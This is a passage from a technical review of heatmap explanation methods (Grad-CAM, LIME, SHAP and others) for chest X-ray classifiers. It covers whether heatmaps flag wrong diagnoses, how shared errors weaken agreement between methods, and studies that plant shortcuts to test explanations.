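| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.0022 (−0.0011 to 0.0052) |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.0087 (−0.0205 to 0.0044) |
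| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.0233 (−0.0315 to −0.0155) |
| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.0002 (−0.0023 to 0.0024) |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.0048 (−0.0004 to 0.0104) |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.0017 (−0.0037 to 0.0068) |

For findings that the networks flagged, the largest gain from enrichment was only 0.0048. Chapagai and colleagues state in their abstract that enrichment never added more than 0.011. That figure is an upper limit taken from the confidence intervals, the highest of which ends at 0.0104. It also covers findings that the networks didn't flag, where the largest gain was 0.0076. The gain of 0.024 in the malaria study came from a vote count that relied on annotators' boxes.

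In Hanoi, each addition to the margin made DenseNet-121's warnings worse. The AUROC fell from 0.685 with the margin alone to 0.669 when the formula included the mirror test, and to 0.646 when it also included enrichment.

DenseNet-121 produced 1,160 flags in Hanoi, of which 656 were wrong. Keeping a random half would leave about 328 wrong flags, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment leaves 292 and keeping the half with the largest margins leaves 244. Even filtering by margin helps only modestly, since it also discards about 168 of the 504 correct flags.

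### A relation that changed between hospitals

In Hanoi, enrichment alone somewhat separated DenseNet-121's correct flags from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.618. The formula fitted on NIH data couldn't use this because it gave enrichment a weight of −0.071. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated heatmaps were slightly more often wrong. When the team refitted the formula on the Hanoi data, the weight was +0.348.

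Chapagai and colleagues describe this as a reversal. For Grad-CAM, the below-chance result at NIH is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for enrichment alone (0.468 to 0.502) includes chance. LIME reverses more clearly between the two new sites, with an AUROC of 0.411 at Stanford (0.359 to 0.460) and 0.600 in Hanoi. From NIH to Hanoi, the AUROC rose from 0.496 to 0.600 for LIME and from 0.454 to 0.556 for SHAP, the same direction as for Grad-CAM.

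The team concludes that the change comes from the network and the hospital, not from Grad-CAM. This is a sound use of several explanation methods. The three methods support a claim about hundreds of X-rays, and the researchers could check each method's enrichment against labels, which a doctor with one patient would not have.

Much of the change probably comes from the mix of findings. At NIH, DenseNet-121's flags had a median enrichment of 1.94 for cardiomegaly and 1.44 for infiltration, a vague term for shadowing in the lung.

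| | Correct cardiomegaly flags | Correct infiltration flags | AUROC within each finding | AUROC for all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Hospital B | 30 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Enrichment does not indicate whether a particular cardiomegaly flag is right, yet it looks useful at hospital A and misleading at hospital B. The real data show a milder version of this pattern. For all flags together, enrichment's AUROC was 0.484 at NIH and 0.618 in Hanoi. Within single findings, the medians were closer, at 0.51 and 0.53. Across findings and sites, enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 comparisons for DenseNet-121 and in none of 23 for ViT-B/16. The margin beat chance in 14 of the 20 and 18 of the 23.

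Labels and imaging may also contribute. The NIH labels come from written reports and contain errors, so some of the flags counted as wrong at NIH are probably real findings with heatmaps that match them. The Hanoi images are all posteroanterior (the beam passes from back to front), while in 38% of the NIH test images the beam passes from front to back.

### Refitting with local labels

A hospital could avoid the wrong weight by labelling some of its own X-rays and refitting the formula. Chapagai and colleagues tried this in an analysis they added later and call exploratory. No refitted formula clearly improved the detection of wrong flags at any site. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, for example, the gain was 0.0091, with a confidence interval from −0.0080 to 0.0240.

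The results were more positive for missed findings, where the network failed to flag a disease that the patient had. Enrichment worked in reverse here, because DenseNet-121's heatmaps were more concentrated on the chest for missed findings than for findings that were truly absent. The AUROC was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. A score this far below 0.5 is useful because reversing the ranking turns 0.221 into 0.779.

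The team interprets these cases as near misses, in which the network found evidence of disease in the chest but too little to reach the threshold. The margin already reflects this, and it did better than reversed enrichment at NIH (0.830) and in Hanoi (0.842). At Stanford the two were equal, at about 0.70. After refitting, adding enrichment improved the detection of missed findings in three cases:

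| Network and site | Gain in AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.030 | 0.020 to 0.041 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.024 | 0.018 to 0.029 |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.052 | 0.028 to 0.078 |

The gain was largest where the margin was weakest (AUROC 0.585). None of these gains was available before the move to new hospitals. DenseNet-121's weight for enrichment was −0.01 at NIH, so a formula fitted there practically ignored enrichment, but the weight was −0.50 at Stanford and −0.71 in Hanoi.

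Chapagai and colleagues advise hospitals to use their labelled cases to reset thresholds and confidence scores instead. They don't compare the two uses directly, but the edema result makes the advice plausible. The network ranks edema with an AUROC of 0.83 but finds only one case in 121, so it mainly needs a lower threshold.

### How far the three methods agreed

The team measured agreement between methods as the Spearman correlation of their enrichment values over the same flags. Each range covers the three sites, and where two pairs of methods share a row, it covers both pairs.

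| Methods | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.657 to 0.792 | 0.079 to 0.222, including Grad-CAM and LIME |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.063 to 0.454, including Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.508 to 0.615 |

LIME differed most from the other two methods on the convolutional network, DenseNet-121, while Grad-CAM differed most on the transformer, ViT-B/16. A rule that trusts whichever two methods agree would therefore rely on different pairs for the two networks. The team used a gradient-based version of SHAP, which may partly explain why it matched Grad-CAM more closely on DenseNet-121, but on ViT-B/16 it matched LIME more closely, even though LIME uses no gradients.

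These correlations are also less informative than a direct comparison of the heatmaps. Two heatmaps with the same enrichment can highlight opposite lungs, so the locations highlighted by the methods may have differed more than the correlations suggest.

All three methods were poor at separating ViT-B/16's correct flags from its wrong ones. LIME and SHAP enrichment had AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site, about as low as Grad-CAM's. The Grad-CAM heatmaps still depended on what the networks had learned. When the team replaced the final layer's learned weights with random ones, the average correlation between the old and new heatmaps was only 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for ViT-B/16.

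### Why the heatmap adds up to the score

For DenseNet-121, a short calculation shows how closely the Grad-CAM heatmap is tied to the score it explains. The network's last convolutional layer produces 1,024 channels, each a grid of 10 by 10 cells. The network averages every channel over its $Z = 100$ cells, multiplies each average by a learned weight $w_k$ for the finding, and adds up the results together with a constant $b$:

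$$y = b + \sum_k w_k \Big(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The order of addition doesn't matter, so we can first add up the weighted channels at each cell. Writing $M_{ij} = \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$ for that sum gives

$$y = b + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} = Z\,(y - b).$$

The grid $M$ is the class activation map, which *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced to locate objects. That paper sets $b$ to zero and adds up the cells instead of averaging them, so its map sums exactly to the score. With averaging and a constant, the map sums to the score apart from the factor $Z$ and the shift $b$.

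Grad-CAM produces the same grid here. The gradient of the score with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w_k/Z$ in every cell, so Grad-CAM's channel weight is also $w_k/Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that the two maps match up to a constant factor in such networks, except that Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Chapagai and colleagues confirmed the match on eight X-rays, where the maps differed by at most 0.000015 against a peak of 31.25.

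A strong heatmap therefore adds no independent support to a high pneumonia score, because it only shows where in the image the evidence for that score lies. A confident wrong score must also produce a map full of apparent evidence. SHAP's sum rule has a similar effect for any network. When DenseNet-121 gives a diagnosis a high score, Grad-CAM and SHAP must both show strong evidence for it and can differ only in where they locate that evidence.

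The score does not determine the location, so enrichment could have worked. For example, a tiny network could have four cells, two in the chest and two outside it, and a constant $b$ of −0.5.

| | Chest cells | Cells outside | Sum | Score | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 3 and 1 | −1 and 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Map B | −1 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Both maps give a score of 4/4 − 0.5 = 0.5, so confidence is the same for both. Enrichment, which uses only the positive values, is higher for map A, where 4 of the 5 positive points lie in the chest, than for map B, where only 1 does. If wrong flags tended to look like map B, enrichment would have been an excellent warning of errors.

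Enrichment did not separate correct flags from wrong ones. DenseNet-121's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both groups, and fewer than 3% of flags had enrichment below 1. Among flags, the correlation between enrichment and the margin was at most 0.15 in either direction, so enrichment provided new information, but that information had little to do with whether the flag was right.

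### Real abnormalities with the wrong name

Wrong flags look plausible partly because the classifier may have found a real abnormality and given it the wrong name. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, examined this kind of error on 15,000 of the Hanoi X-rays. They used integrated gradients to make 1,528 heatmaps for three networks and compared the heatmaps with boxes on which at least two radiologists agreed.

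For false positives with the wrong label, the heatmaps concentrated on real abnormal areas an average of 9.8% more than chance would predict. A reviewer who accepted predictions because the heatmap covered an abnormality would have accepted many wrong ones. Even for correct predictions, the heatmaps' match with the boxes was modest, with a highest value of 0.153 on the study's main measure.

A heatmap could also pick out a finding that the network missed. For one of the networks, this happened in 51.4% of missed findings, which the study calls "attentive" misses, including every missed case of cardiomegaly. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap between a heatmap and a box is not evidence of a correct diagnosis. Their audit left out three important findings, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and used a single dataset, so it couldn't have detected a change between hospitals.

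The chest X-ray study's DenseNet-121 also marginally failed a test with randomised weights. Its heatmaps after randomisation still had a correlation of 0.512 with the originals, compared with 0.030 for the DenseNet-121 that Chapagai and colleagues tested with Grad-CAM. The studies trained their networks separately and used different explanation methods, so passing the test in one setting is weak evidence of passing in another.

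Chapagai and colleagues cite one earlier attempt to combine explanation quality with confidence on chest X-rays. In that 2026 study, Ademola and Bodhani used the combination to decide when a classifier should defer to a human. According to Chapagai and colleagues, the gains were marginal even within one dataset.

### LIME, SHAP and human readers

The team tested the third hypothesis only with Grad-CAM. To save time, it ran LIME and SHAP on at most 500 X-rays per site, with none from the half of the NIH patients used to fit the formulas. This limitation matters most for ViT-B/16, because the team considers Grad-CAM a weak method for that network and prefers LIME and SHAP. Adding either of them to confidence seems unlikely to bring a large gain, however, since their enrichment alone was close to chance.

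The study also had no human readers. A radiologist would notice more about a heatmap than how much of it lies in the chest. A bright patch over the top of the lung would look odd for an enlarged heart, though it would count as perfectly placed under enrichment. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested three types of explanation with 85 healthcare practitioners who read chest X-rays with the help of an AI, so such experiments are feasible. An experiment at a new hospital would need to include wrong flags with plausible heatmaps, the usual kind here.

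The study's most important gap for combining methods is that it measured how often the three methods disagreed but not whether they disagreed more on wrong flags, which would test disagreement as a warning. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement might behave differently from enrichment. They could run a first test with their existing heatmaps. The 500 Hanoi X-rays with LIME and SHAP heatmaps for DenseNet-121 should contain about 810 flags, roughly 350 correct and 460 wrong. If the flags were independent, a test on that many would have an 80% chance of detecting a disagreement score with an AUROC of 0.56, well below the margin's 0.685.

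## When all the methods miss the same thing: shortcuts and shared errors

Disagreement between heatmaps can help a doctor notice an error only if the explanation methods don't all make it. If every method marks the same wrong place, a side-by-side panel looks reassuring, averaging the heatmaps doesn't correct the error, and a vote unanimously picks the wrong place. Agreement is therefore less useful the more often the methods make the same mistake.

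### Three methods and one lesion

Suppose a classifier is equally likely to have used a lesion or something else. An explanation method marks the lesion with probability 0.8 if the classifier used it and 0.3 if it didn't. When one method marks the lesion, the probability that the classifier used it rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%.

If three such methods make independent errors, all three mark the lesion with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 when the classifier used it and 0.3³ = 0.027 when it didn't. When all three mark it, the probability that the classifier used it is therefore 0.512/0.539, or 95%. If the methods always err together, the second and third add no information, and the probability stays at 73%.

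Real methods lie somewhere in between. Suppose that on a share $c$ of images all three methods give the same answer for a common reason, and that on the rest they err independently. The correlation between any two methods' answers is then $c$, and the probability becomes

$$\frac{0.8c + 0.512(1-c)}{0.8c + 0.512(1-c) + 0.3c + 0.027(1-c)}.$$

| Correlation between the methods' answers | Probability that the classifier used the lesion |
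|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 73% |

A correlation of only 0.2 removes about a third of what the second and third methods added. Adding more methods doesn't help. With ten methods and the same correlation, unanimous agreement gives an 80% probability that the classifier used the lesion, compared with 87% for three methods. Ten independent methods would rarely all mark the lesion, even if the classifier used it, so unanimous agreement is more likely to have a common cause.

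The probability that a classifier used the lesion also depends on how common such classifiers are. If only one in ten uses the lesion, agreement among three methods that this one did raises the probability to 68% when their errors are independent and 23% when their errors are fully shared. All these figures concern what the classifier used, not whether the patient has the disease.

### What the methods have in common

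Explanation methods can make the same mistake because they share parts of their calculations.

| Shared ingredient | Methods affected | Possible shared error |
|---|---|---|
| The network | All | Its layers respond strongly to sharp edges, so a rib or a printed letter stands out even if it hardly affected the diagnosis |
| Gradients | Plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM | Where the score has levelled off, the gradient is near zero and real evidence looks unimportant |
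| Images with hidden regions | LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion | A grey patch over healthy lung looks like an opacity and raises the pneumonia score, so the healthy lung appears to be evidence against pneumonia |
| The reference image | Integrated gradients, gradient-based SHAP | With an all-black reference, dark areas get almost no credit |

A black reference image could hide the evidence for a pneumothorax, in which air collects outside the lung and looks nearly black on an X-ray. Integrated gradients scales each pixel's credit by its change from the reference, so the trapped air would get almost no credit, however much the classifier relied on it. A version of SHAP with the same reference has the same problem, so both methods would show the dark area as unimportant.

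*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares reference images on chest X-rays, brain MRI and manometry, which records pressure inside the body. It recommends replacing the standard references with counterfactual images. Counterfactual images avoid the black-pixel problem but make the heatmap depend on how well the software alters the scan.

Grad-CAM uses gradients, while LIME hides regions of the image, so they probably share fewer errors than Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which both use gradients. Experiments are needed to measure the difference.

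### A hospital tag in hand X-rays

On ordinary scans, nobody can measure probabilities like the 0.8 and 0.3 in the example, because nobody knows what the classifier used. Researchers therefore plant a shortcut. They add a mark to the training images of one class, check that the classifier has learned to rely on it, and see whether the heatmaps show it.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained a model on photographs in which all the birds had a sky background and all the dogs a bamboo forest. The heatmaps reflected these backgrounds, but people who saw the heatmaps still didn't clearly reject the faulty model.

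The researchers in that experiment knew which shortcut to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user doesn't. They trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty.

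To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on it if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class with the shortcut, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every shortcut.

They then made heatmaps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, and compared each with an ideal heatmap that marks only the shortcut. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for images with the tag.

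| Images and network | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays, relies on the tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee X-rays, normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
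| Dogs, normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods mark the tag when the network relies on it, but they mark it only a little less when the network doesn't. For the dogs, plain gradients match the tag slightly better in the normal network than in the one that relies on the tag. Someone who saw a bright tag in all four heatmaps would conclude that the network had learned a shortcut, but on these figures, agreement among the methods is very weak evidence of that.

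By contrast, all four methods missed the blurred background on hand X-rays. The heatmaps of networks that relied on the blur had a similarity of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the ideal heatmap. This result is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the study's appendix seems to report the same comparison under a different name, with values from 0.49 to 0.92.

Adebayo and colleagues also simulated a user who has no images with the shortcut. They compared the heatmaps of the faulty and normal networks on clean hand X-rays. For guided backpropagation the similarity was 0.75, so its heatmaps hardly reveal that anything is wrong. For the other three methods it was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the study's scale. Those heatmaps did change, but a hospital with a single network has nothing to compare them with. Heatmaps of images without the tag also can't show that the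 tag is the problem.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The faulty network had a median rating of 4 when participants saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad heatmaps. Telling them in advance about possible shortcuts didn't change either figure. The median fell to 2 only among participants who knew about the possible shortcuts and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV helps only if someone already suspects the tag and collects images of it.

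In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reported that explanations often do contain substantial information about a planted shortcut, but in a form that people can't see. That would fit the changed heatmaps on clean hand X-rays. This finding suggests comparing explanations with software, and gives little support to panels that a doctor has to interpret by eye.

### Tags, bright lines and a blocked corner

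All four methods in the hand X-ray study use gradients, so their common failures could be a problem with gradients alone. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) included methods of several kinds. They trained classifiers to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection, and planted one of three shortcuts: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines, or a slanted blocked area at the bottom of the image. They varied the share of enlarged-heart training X-rays with the shortcut from 0% to 100% and never added it to the other training X-rays.

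They compared guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation on a ResNet50 network. Gifsplanation generates altered X-rays that would change the network's answer. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier that makes a map for each disease and then bases its diagnosis on these maps, so its explanation is part of its calculation.

Their main measure is the share of the shortcut's pixels that fall within the top 10% of the heatmap. A random heatmap would score 0.10. A small tag can score up to 1, but a shortcut that covers a fifth of the image can't score above 0.5, so scores for shortcuts of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

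SHAP detected the tag extremely well but the bright lines poorly. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a small tag often fits inside the regions that SHAP hides, while a long thin line crosses many regions that are mostly ordinary tissue. The two gradient-based methods did poorly, and guided backpropagation's scores were similar whether or not the training images contained the shortcut.

In the example images with bright lines, only Attri-Net highlighted the lines in a way that a person could recognise. The other five methods, which use gradients, hidden regions or generated images, did not. Combining those five would probably not have helped a reader who didn't already suspect the lines. Adding Attri-Net wouldn't solve this, because it explains only its own predictions and not those of the ResNet50 that a hospital might be using. *Attri-Net* (2024) reports a later experiment with a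 planted tag, in which the model's map for an enlarged heart covered 74.7% of the tag's pixels. After the researchers guided the training away from the tag, this fell to 0.2%.

The tag results also show a weakness of majority votes. If SHAP highlights the tag but Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation do not, a two-to-one vote wrongly excludes the tag.

One control in this study is weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues expect a good method to score 0 when no training image had the shortcut, since the classifier can't have learned it. But they scored only images whose prediction changed when they added the shortcut. The shortcut did affect the output for those images, so a faithful heatmap should mark it, even if no training image had it.

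Both studies also report each method's results separately, so they don't show how often the methods miss the shortcut in the same image. We would need that figure to estimate the correlation between the methods' errors, and it could be calculated from the studies' existing heatmaps.

### A watermark that stands out in every heatmap

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether heatmaps mark a feature because the network learned to use it or because it stands out. They made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. In the first, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark in a fixed place, so networks could use it as a shortcut. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermark. They trained 25 networks on each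 version and tested them on all three.

| AUROC | Test: watermark mostly on dogs | Test: balanced | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the watermark mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Trained on balanced data | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| Trained without a watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the top row did much worse once the watermark no longer indicated a dog, which shows that they had learned the shortcut. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three tests.

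The researchers then made heatmaps with deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation), integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. They divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was about 2 for images with the watermark and about 1 for the same images without it, whichever data the network had been trained on.

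Across all the networks, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative in training explained only 2% to 3%. An edge filter, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

In the lesion example, this result raises the 0.3 probability that a method marks the lesion when the classifier ignored it. If the lesion stands out so much that this probability is 0.7, agreement among three methods with independent errors gives only a 60% probability that the classifier used the lesion. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions on MRI and cancer cells in tissue samples often stand out in this way. The heatmaps in the earlier brain study could therefore have agreed on a clear tumour partly because it was bright.

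The comparison with networks that had never seen a watermark is harder to interpret. Explanations of these networks gave the watermark even more importance than explanations of the others. But the networks' AUROC fell from 0.898 to 0.847 when most dog images had the watermark, so the watermark did affect their output, and a faithful method should show that. The balanced networks are better evidence, although they may have used the watermarked pixels to work out what lay underneath.

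The most useful finding for anyone combining methods is that the earlier agreement between the five methods depended partly on how the software stores brightness. Reversing the colour code, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white, left the pictures looking the same, and new networks learned them equally well. Deconvolution and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation still gave the watermark extra importance. But the other version and SHAP now gave it less importance than they gave the same area without a watermark, and integrated gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training.

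A likely reason is that several of these methods multiply a gradient by a pixel's value or by its difference from a reference image. Bright pixels then get high scores when white is encoded as 1 and low scores when white is encoded as 0. Users of integrated gradients can easily check for this by repeating the calculation with a white reference instead of a black one. An area that is important only with the black reference may be highlighted because it is bright.

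The study tested only one type of convolutional network, on everyday photographs with default settings, and did not include Grad-CAM or LIME. Because the researchers removed the signs of the scores, they couldn't see whether a method correctly showed the watermark as evidence for "dog". Repeating the study with hospital tags on X-rays and with methods that hide parts of the image would be well worth doing.

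### Shortcuts that are missing from the image

Some shortcuts affect a diagnosis by their absence. If a classifier has learned to associate a hospital tag with pneumonia, it may classify an X-ray without the tag as healthy. No heatmap method can mark the missing tag on that X-ray.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates this with photographs of sheep and a patch planted in the training images. The classifier misclassified a sheep because of the patch, even though the patch was not in the test photograph, and Grad-CAM highlighted mostly the sheep. The study's own method, which traces a prediction back to pixels in the training images, gave the patch more importance as the classifier relied on it more.

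The watermark experiment measured the same blind spot. When the watermark was always in the same position and appeared mostly on dogs, its absence was good evidence for a cat. But in images without the watermark, the five methods gave that position only about average importance.

Other shortcuts are in the image but people can't see them. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Puyol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) notes that networks can recognise a patient's sex from a brain MRI, while clinicians generally can't identify the features that reveal it. If a classifier used those features, the heatmaps could all be faithful and agree with each other, but a radiologist would still see only ordinary brain tissue.

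### Poor localisation and unfaithful heatmaps

Two benchmarks on chest X-rays are often cited as evidence that heatmaps are unreliable. They mostly measured plausibility, not faithfulness.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists outlined them again as a human benchmark. The researchers included only X-rays on which the networks had correctly detected the finding.

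Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM's IoU was significantly lower than the radiologists' for five of the ten findings and higher for two, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation. The gap was largest for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Two ways of choosing the heatmap threshold led to similar conclusions.

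The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, show why such a gap is hard to interpret. The networks detected these devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The networks may have recognised something that accompanies the devices, such as the way technicians position very ill patients. In that case, the heatmap could be faithful and the classifier would be using a shortcut. Alternatively, the networks may have used the tubes themselves, and Grad-CAM's grid may have been too coarse to locate anything so thin. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the explanation method is at fault.

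Digitally removing the tube could show which explanation is right. If the score falls sharply, the network used the tube and the heatmap was wrong, but if the score hardly changes, the network relied on something else. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a user might also reject a correct heatmap in such a case.

Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight heatmap methods on X-rays with pneumonia or pneumothorax, and concluded that heatmaps need additional scrutiny before use in medicine. The study also compared two networks, and Elangovan and Ting report that heatmaps were more useful for InceptionV3 than for DenseNet-121. The XRAI method gave the most repeatable heatmaps for InceptionV3 but performed differently for DenseNet-121, and the two networks' heatmaps were consistently dissimilar.

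The differences found in each benchmark do not prove that the heatmaps were unfaithful, because two networks can use different evidence for the same diagnosis. Randomising a network's learned weights, as Chapagai and colleagues did, tests faithfulness more directly. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which heatmaps barely changed after such randomisation, which suggests that the heatmaps reflected edges in the image. Methods that fail this test can still agree perfectly with one another.

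### The case for methods that differ in kind

Supporters of combining methods can reply, with some justification, that these experiments mostly compare similar methods. SHAP found the planted tag in the chest X-rays when the gradient-based methods did poorly, and a reversed colour code was enough to make five methods that work backward through the network disagree. If Grad-CAM and LIME both mark a region, shared gradients can't explain their agreement.

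But whether agreement is the right rule depends on the purpose. Suppose three methods make independent errors, and each marks a shortcut with probability 0.8 if the classifier uses it and 0.3 if it doesn't.

| Rule for reporting a shortcut | Detects a shortcut in use | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| At least one method marks it | 99% | 66% |
| At least two methods mark it | 90% | 22% |
| All three methods mark it | 51% | 3% |

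A developer looking for shortcuts before a classifier reaches patients should follow up anything that even one method marks, because a false alarm leads only to an extra experiment. A developer who required all three methods to agree would miss half of the shortcuts. For a doctor who wants reassurance about one patient, a false signal is more serious, because it could lead to a wrong treatment.

Both rules get worse when the methods share errors. If the methods always err together, each of the three rules detects 80% of shortcuts and raises false alarms 30% of the time, so extra methods bring no benefit. The bright lines on chest X-rays came close to this case, even though the methods differed widely. Adding evidence that doesn't come from heatmaps of one network may therefore help more than adding methods.

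### Comparing heatmaps from three networks

One alternative is to keep the explanation method fixed and change the network. Achara, Puyol-Antón and Hammers introduced this approach in 2025, and *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) extended it to single images.

To check whether a chest X-ray classifier uses the patient's sex, for example, auditors train two more networks. One predicts sex. The other predicts the disease from data in which the sexes are about equally represented. The software divides each heatmap into a grid and ranks the cells by importance. It then measures how much the ranking of the audited network ($u$) resembles that of the sex network ($v$) after removing whatever the balanced network ($w$) explains. If $r$ is the ordinary correlation between two rankings, the result is

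$$\rho = \frac{r_{uv} - r_{uw}\,r_{vw}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{uw}^2)(1-r_{vw}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the audited network's ranking has a correlation of 0.6 with the sex network's and 0.5 with the balanced network's, and the correlation between the sex and balanced networks' rankings is 0.4. Then $\rho$ is 0.4/0.79, or about 0.5, which suggests a shortcut. If the correlation between the audited and sex networks' rankings were only 0.2, $\rho$ would be 0, because the balanced network's ranking would account for all of the resemblance.

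This design deals with some shared errors. If an explanation method always marks sharp edges, the edges stand out in all three heatmaps, and the formula removes much of the resulting similarity. Running several methods on one network provides no such baseline.

The 2026 study tested the approach on five datasets, including images of chest X-rays, skin lesions and tissue samples. It grouped images by their pattern of shortcut use and found that error rates differed between the groups. Covering the regions linked to the real task made the classifiers perform considerably worse, so the classifiers did use evidence in those regions.

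However, auditors have to know which attribute to test and need enough balanced data to train the other networks. The maps can also be misread, because a cell counts as support for a shortcut whether both networks rank it higher or both rank it lower than the balanced network predicts. A highlighted cell may therefore be one that the two networks ignore.

### Generated images and physicians

Heatmaps show where a classifier found its evidence, and an image-generating model can show what would have to change there to alter the classifier's output. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined both methods to audit COVID-19 classifiers in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, and DeGrave and colleagues later added review by physicians. Heatmaps, generated images and physician review each provide information that the other two can't.

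If a heatmap is bright near the collarbone, the classifier may have responded to the bone, the lung behind it or a catheter. A version of the X-ray generated to raise the disease score might add a catheter and leave the bone and lung unchanged. The generated image doesn't show whether a catheter is a sign of disease or a result of treatment, so a physician has to decide. The physician couldn't have started from the original X-ray alone, because it doesn't show which details the classifier used.

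*Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) describes DiffChest, a system for chest X-rays that generates images exaggerating what the model associates with a disease. A radiologist with twelve years of experience looked for possible shortcuts, such as catheters, in these images. Three radiologists then checked real X-rays and found the same features in a large proportion of them.

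The last step matters because a generator can invent details. Finding the catheters in real X-rays shows that the association exists in the data, but another hospital's classifier may not rely on it, since a classifier can ignore a catheter that often appears alongside pneumonia.

An image generator can also share the classifier's errors if both learned from the same X-rays. It may draw a catheter whenever it adds pneumonia, because the two often appeared together in those X-rays. If the pneumonia score then rises, the auditor can't tell which change caused it. *RoentMod* uses edited chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts. Such edits are most informative when they change one thing at a time. An auditor could add only a catheter to a healthy X-ray, ask a radiologist to confirm that nothing else has changed, and measure how far the pneumonia score rises.
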